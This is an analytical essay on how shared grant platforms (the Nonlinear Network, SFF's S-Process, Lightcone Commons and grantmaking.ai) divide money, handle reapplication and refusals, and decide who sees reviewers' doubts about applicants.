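When FTX collapsed in late 2022, Nonlinear set up an emergency fund to make bridge grants. With applicants' permission, it shared their applications with about 30 other donors through a database. Some donors investigated applications together, while others, including Scott Alexander, preferred to leave the decisions to Nonlinear. The group gave away roughly $500,000, and Nonlinear guessed that sharing the applications may have quadrupled the number of people funded and increased donations tenfold.

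Nonlinear had nothing to compare these results with, and the circumstances were unusual. People who needed a bridge grant because a donor had gone bankrupt were no worse than other applicants. The Nonlinear Network of spring 2023, the programme that Zabel and Woods argued about, also welcomed people other funders had rejected, so adverse selection was a greater risk there.

Applicants to Nonlinear's network could paste in an application they had written for another funder. About 50 donors could look through the proposals that matched their interests and contact the applicants they liked. Nobody had to send a refusal, which Nonlinear presented to donors as an advantage. But an applicant who heard nothing couldn't tell whether the donors had disliked the proposal or never opened it. If a later funder asked about earlier refusals, the applicant would have nothing definite to report.

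If each of the 50 donors had only a 1% chance of backing a particular weak project, there was a 39% chance that at least one would fund it, about the same as with ten ordinary funders who each have a 5% chance. Nonlinear doesn't seem to have published what the network's donors funded, so it isn't clear whether the network mostly rescued good projects or weak ones.

### How the money gets divided

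Later platforms help donors share decisions as well as applications. The oldest is SFF's S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each recommender (SFF's term for an evaluator) states how valuable another dollar would be to each project. The first $50,000 might let a team hire a badly needed engineer, while the next $50,000 might only buy slightly better computers. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), software then cycles through the recommenders, each time giving money to whatever that recommender values most. The funder rates the recommenders in a similar way, so the ones it trusts most direct more money.

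Lightcone Commons uses a redesigned version for several funders at once. If Dorota applied there, *Lightcone Commons* describes roughly what would happen:

1. Staff read her application, rate it from one to five stars, tag its subject and run it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.
2. Evaluators decide whether to read it. Those who do can place it in their "funding order", the order in which they would spend money if they were the only funder.
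3. Each funder writes a funding order too, listing projects, evaluators or both. A funder might let one evaluator direct its first $1m and then divide the next $1m between that evaluator and another.
4. If several funders want to pay for the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.
5. Everyone sees the proposed grants. If one funder changes its plans, the others can respond. Once they have all approved, they have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars any funder that doesn't from future rounds.

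Suppose a funder with a $10m budget wants to give a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $5m wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $67,000 and the smaller one about $33,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of about $83,000. It pays more despite having half the budget because it wants to give the project more.

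Lightcone Commons explains on its website that donors to nonprofits usually want to go last, because if someone else pays for a project, they have more money left for the things only they care about. Splitting the cost automatically reduces what a funder gains by waiting, so if it still doesn't support a project, that should be better evidence that it has a low opinion of the project. A funder could still leave out a popular project and let the others pay. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

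### One enthusiast is still enough

The project in this example gets $150,000, which is the most that either funder wanted to give. If the larger funder dropped out, the smaller one would pay the whole $150,000 and have $67,000 less for other projects. So the most optimistic funder still decides, as in the unilateralist's curse, and nobody else on the platform can veto the grant.

If each of Lightcone Commons' fifteen evaluators had a 5% chance of liking a weak project, the chance that at least one would like it would be 54%. If only five of them read it, the chance would be 23%.

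An evaluator who likes a project can direct money to it only if a funder chooses to follow them, and they also have to rank it against other projects. If fifteen evaluators shared $45m equally, each would direct $3m, enough for 50 projects of Dorota's size but only five or six grants of SFF's recent average size. A limited budget therefore raises the standard a project must meet here too.

Applicants also get fewer independent opinions when funders follow evaluators. *Lightcone Commons* suggests that a funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours. A funder who has to get to know the evaluators first should allow about 10 hours, and one who wants to choose projects directly should allow about 50. Busy funders will probably follow an evaluator. If eight of them follow the same one, Dorota's chances with all eight depend on that evaluator's opinion.

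The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results give some idea of how often a project gets money without broad support. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants totalling $34.3m and divides each one among the "tracks", or groups of recommenders, that supported it. The main track had six members, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks had three each.

A single track provided all the money for 30 of the 88 grants. These grants averaged about $150,000, compared with about $510,000 for the rest. AI Safety Camp, which had struggled after the LTFF refused it, received $200,000, all from the Freedom track. Tracks that gave a project nothing didn't necessarily dislike it, since they may have ranked it just below the point where their money ran out, or another track may already have given it as much as they thought it needed.

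SFF has two features that favour projects with wider support. One is the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated recommender whose values are the average of the other recommenders' values. Averaging was one of the best protections against harmful projects in the earlier comparison of decision rules. But the simulated recommender directed only about 10% of the money in 2025, spread over 31 grants, and about 16% in 2026. Averaging also doesn't fully remove the influence of a single enthusiast. If one of twelve recommenders thinks a project is twelve times as valuable as the usual grant and the others think it's worthless, its average value is the same as the usual grant's.

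The other feature is the matching pledge, which SFF pays only if outside donors contribute too. Pledges made up about $9.7m of the 2025 recommendations, including $110,000 of AI Safety Camp's $200,000. This mildly resembles requiring a second approval, although the approval may come from loyal supporters who haven't examined the plans closely. SFF's software favours applicants who accept part of their money this way. Lightcone Commons tells its evaluators to treat matching like any other evidence about whether a grant is worth making.

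### Paying first and settling up later

An applicant to SFF uses the same form for a fast grant and for the next full round. If she wins both, SFF counts the fast grant towards the final amount. The organisations recommended in 2025 had already received about $6.7m in fast grants, about $0.6m of which exceeded the amounts recommended for them in the full round. These figures exclude any fast grants to projects that weren't recommended in the full round.

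Lightcone Commons makes the person who chose the fast grant bear more of the risk. A funder can give a budget to a "direct grantor", Lightcone's version of a regrantor, to spend immediately. If the grantor gives Dorota $10,000 and the next round also supports her, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. If the round gives her nothing, the grantor has $10,000 less to spend on other projects. Lightcone does encourage funders to repay part of the money when a project narrowly missed being funded.

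Grantors who keep backing projects that nobody else likes will therefore run out of money, unless a funder tops up their budgets. This discourages weak grants but can't undo a harmful one, because the project has already spent the money. A grantor who funds an excellent project that the evaluators don't yet understand also loses as much as one who funds a bad idea. *Lightcone Commons* encourages funders to give more to grantors whose grants turn out to have a large impact, but finding out may take years.

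### Applying in public

grantmaking.ai shows much more of the process to applicants and the public. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes it as a database in which every organisation, researcher and project can have a lasting profile. The people behind a profile can add how much money they have left, how much they need and the status of their applications to other funders. Experienced reviewers publish their favourites, and anyone can comment.

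Recording applications would make disclosure easier. If Dorota's profile listed a pending application to GTR, donors could see that she had applied there too, and she would have to enter it only once. But the entry could reveal a refusal she hadn't planned to mention. If it disappeared after two months and no GTR grant replaced it, most readers would guess that GTR had turned her down. Some applicants will probably list an application only after it succeeds.

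The first grant round offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project, and even the maximum was slightly too little for Dorota. According to the launch announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, applications were mostly public, though applicants could keep sensitive details private. Applicants had to update their pages if they got money elsewhere during the round, and successful ones had to publish brief quarterly reports. Like most of the application forms described earlier, the rules required applicants to report other funding but not refusals.

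Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch were the three official reviewers. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away as regrantors. This rewards people for assessing projects carefully and could help the field find new grantmakers. But if commenters are judged by popularity, it also rewards them for saying what others already think.

The 33 grants averaged about $30,000. After the initial screening, the reviewers still had 438 applications to consider in a few weeks, or 146 each if divided equally. That workload is another reason not to read much into a refusal from that round. The organisers had hoped to give away about $1m every month if the first round went well. According to Manifund, they said in a retrospective on 14 August that they had "many ideas for the future" but needed time to settle their plans, and by 1 November they hadn't announced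 a second round.

### Who sees the doubts, and when

The four platforms handle doubts about a project very differently.

| Platform | Is trying again cheaper? | Can later funders see earlier doubts? | Do evaluators judge before seeing others' views? | Can applicants answer criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear Network | Yes, they can paste in an old application | Only if donors share them | Mostly, unless donors discuss the project first | Only if a donor contacts them |
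| SFF | Somewhat, one form covers a fast grant and the next round | Rarely, if they are outside SFF | Partly, they revise their values after discussion | Rarely, since most refused applicants get no feedback |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes, they can keep editing the same application | Yes, if the evaluator makes them widely visible | Not by default | Only if someone tells them about it |
| grantmaking.ai | Yes, they keep a public profile | Yes, if they are public, and sometimes if they are private | Not in the first round | Yes, if it is public |

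One reader of the grantmaking.ai announcement, Ethan, worried that reviewers would rely too much on the first few comments or on famous names. He suggested collecting everyone's first impressions privately and then seeing how they changed after discussion. The organisers agreed. They had considered hiding reviewers' private scores from each other but decided not to in this round, and said they might later.

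Hiding the scores at first would have taken very little effort and guarded against a cascade. It could also have shown how much public discussion changes people's minds, which few grant programmes have measured.

Lightcone Commons has a similar problem that is harder to fix. By default, evaluators and funders can see everyone's funding orders, and they see the staff's star ratings before they read an application. The ratings are meant to help them choose what to read, so hiding them would make them useless. A commenter on *Lightcone Commons* asked whether staff would judge a project's merits or only the clarity of the application, and whether their personal criteria would affect where the money went.

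Shared application platforms could change reapplying a lot. Suppose staff rate every application first, giving high ratings to 80% of good projects and 30% of weak ones. Five independent evaluators, with the same error rates as ordinary funders, then read each highly rated application, and they fund a project if at least one of them approves it. In the invented pool of 1,000 projects, the evaluators would fund 155 good projects and 54 weak ones. Without the staff ratings, they would fund 194 good projects and 181 weak ones, but they would have to read every application.

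The ratings therefore prevent 127 mistaken grants but also keep 39 good projects from being funded. That is worthwhile if the benefit of funding a good project is less than about 3.3 times the waste from funding a weak one, but not if the field depends on rare, very large successes. Staff could estimate how many good projects they are missing by sending evaluators a random sample of low-rated applications without their star ratings.

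In SFF's main round, all recommenders had to skim applications, and at least one investigated each application in more depth. Mowshowitz found the workload unmanageable. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators stick to the subjects they know, which should improve their work, but an unfunded application may have been read only by staff. Other funders should usually treat not being funded there as weaker evidence against a project than a refusal from SFF.

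Later evaluators are also more likely to see doubts about an applicant on Lightcone Commons. In future rounds, they will see past comments about an organisation if the commenters made them widely visible, but the applicant won't see them. An evaluator can keep a document private, share it with particular people, show it to all funders and evaluators, or show it to everyone on the platform except applicants. An evaluator who agreed with weeatquince that applicants should see what grantmakers tell each other would have to send Dorota the comments separately.

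If she did hear about a criticism, she could respond quickly, because applicants can edit their applications at any time. But edits can make earlier comments out of date. An evaluator might write in October that her main experiment repeats published work, and the applicant might replace that experiment in November. In January, another evaluator could read the old comment beside the new proposal and think she hadn't noticed the problem. Each comment should show its date and link to the version of the application it discusses.

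Direct grantors may also miss some warnings, because they can't read an assessment that an evaluator shares with "all funders and evaluators" unless they also have one of those roles. They make the fastest decisions and have the least time to investigate, so they probably need the warnings most. A funder could require them to check with an evaluator before making any large grant.

On grantmaking.ai, Dorota could answer a public criticism directly beneath it, and donors could judge both sides. But some reviewers' comments are private, and donors can ask the organisers for access. When the team announced the platform, it hadn't decided how to handle negative comments, which it recognised could help donors but might hurt people. It suggested having an AI system review them or showing them only to verified funders. The second option would spare applicants public embarrassment but prevent them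 from replying.

### When applications move by themselves

In addition to its own applications, Lightcone Commons imported recent ones from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai into its first round, and emailed those applicants instructions for editing them. This was very useful for people waiting to hear from the LTFF when it closed, since their proposals moved to a new platform along with about $2m of the LTFF's money.

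The launch post describes the imported applications as "live" but doesn't specify whether they included any that another funder had already rejected. If they did, an applicant could be rejected in July and be under consideration again in August without reapplying. Evaluators can also recommend projects that have never applied. Getting reconsidered used to depend partly on the applicant's persistence, but on a platform like this it can depend on whether someone remembers the project.

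The same application can also enter several competitions at once. Applicants to the Epistemics Fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, automatically enter the standard round as well, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. The Corrigibility Research Fund ran its first round by email and is moving its second to Lightcone Commons.

With a standing application, trying again takes almost no extra work. Evaluators update their existing priorities each round instead of starting again, so a project that just misses out in one round could get money in the next. Lightcone now hopes to hold a round every month. That wouldn't give Dorota twelve independent chances a year, because many of the evaluators would be the same. Her chances would improve mainly if new evaluators joined, she improved the project, or the amount of money grew.

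In July Lightcone expected the first round to distribute $15m to $25m, but by November it had raised its estimate to about $45m. By mid-November it had decided the grants and published a report on them. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company that Y Combinator once rejected, announced that it would get a total of $275,000 from the platform's funders.

Applying through a different platform doesn't always get a project a new opinion. In 2023 SFF and Lightspeed Grants had no evaluators in common, so someone refused by one had good reason to try the other. But Nate Soares and Mowshowitz were both SFF recommenders in 2025 and now evaluate projects for Lightcone Commons. If they have already considered a project carefully, showing it to them again adds little unless something has changed.

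Moving applications between platforms may also expose them to readers the applicants never agreed to. Applicants may have written to the LTFF expecting only its staff and a few advisers to read their proposals. On Lightcone Commons, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can read an application by default. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, they may also show it to outsiders for advice and publicly reveal that someone applied. Applicants can leave highly sensitive details out of the form and ask evaluators to contact them for those details, but someone whose application has already been moved may learn this too late. It would be safer to ask applicants for permission before importing anything that isn't already public.

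Evaluators may publish their funding orders too, including how much of each recommendation the round paid. This could help applicants a lot. If an evaluator had wanted Dorota to receive $60,000 and the money ran out, another funder could see that someone had examined her project and thought it worth supporting. The 58 projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed but didn't fund would benefit in the same way if other funders could see those endorsements alongside the applications.
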